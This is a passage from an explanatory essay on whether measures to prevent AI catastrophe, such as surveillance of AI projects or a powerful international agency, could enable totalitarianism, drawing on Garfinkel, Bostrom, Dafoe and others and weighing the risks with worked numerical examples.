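Garfinkel explained why this might require extensive surveillance. He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials. If a million people could do so, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using such a weapon in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of someone using one that year. Only very pervasive surveillance could catch them all. He thought that engineered viruses, among other things, might one day create a similar danger. Nick Bostrom took the idea further in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019)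 by imagining a state that makes everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones and uses software to look for signs of a forbidden weapon.

Dafoe wrote that safety may require centralised control of AI development, or "extensive surveillance of AI projects" with the ability to shut them down quickly. He hoped that countries could achieve this by cooperating, but thought it might take a concentration of power and authority, and he referred to the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon". Measures intended to prevent an AI catastrophe could therefore help to bring about robust totalitarianism.

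He described four kinds of international agency, each more powerful than the last. The right-hand column of the table shows what someone would gain by capturing each one.

| The agency's power | What its captor would gain |
|---|---|
| It sets safety standards | Influence over the rules, but no means of enforcing them |
| It also inspects projects and authorises sanctions | Knowledge of rivals' projects and an excuse to punish them |
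| It can force countries to comply | A means of coercing governments |
| It develops the most dangerous AI itself, as a monopoly | The technology, with no rival to fear |

### Does the agenda resolve the conflict?

Dafoe named security and autonomy as two crucial principles and wrote that they are "in tension". He asked for the "least infringing" arrangement that would provide enough stability. He listed elections, independent courts, divided powers and other familiar safeguards against totalitarian capture, and he wanted any powerful agency to be designed with great care.

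This is a sensible start, but it doesn't settle much. "Least infringing" is a relative standard, so if safety required a camera in every home, the least infringing arrangement would include the cameras. The safeguards also come from countries where officials usually carry out court orders. A world agency that controlled the strongest weapons could ignore a court, and no foreign power could make it obey. Caplan's warning about world government applies most strongly to the last two agencies in the table. Dafoe asked the right questions about those agencies but didn't answer them.

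The first two agencies are much safer, because national governments would keep the means of enforcement. Privacy-preserving methods could also help. Garfinkel pointed out that they could let inspectors check whether a country was keeping an agreement without revealing its military or commercial secrets. This would make inspections less threatening and reduce the risk of inspectors abusing what they learn.

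Others still regard the problem as open. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) calls for research on managing global risks without centralising power in ways dictators could exploit. The AI researcher David Krueger wants enforceable international limits on AI and has suggested that the surest way to stop the AI race would be to stop making advanced chips. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* objects that enforcing such limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business.

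Whether a powerful agency is worth the risk depends partly on whether "robust" means permanent. Suppose the agency would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 4%, but had a 5% chance of becoming a worldwide tyranny. If the tyranny would be permanent and as bad as extinction, the agency would barely be worthwhile. If people would overthrow the tyranny within 50 years, the case for the agency would be much stronger. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who would run the agency have an interest in low estimates of the risk of tyranny.

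It also matters how many people the agency would have to watch. Monitoring a few dozen large data centres is very different from making everyone wear a camera, and today's strongest AI systems come from a small number of companies. But suppose that building a dangerous system takes 100,000 specialised chips now and that better methods halve the number needed every year. After ten years it would take about 100 chips, and after 17 years one would be enough. An agency that began by inspecting data centres would then have to inspect offices and homes, or give up trying to stop everyone from building such a system.
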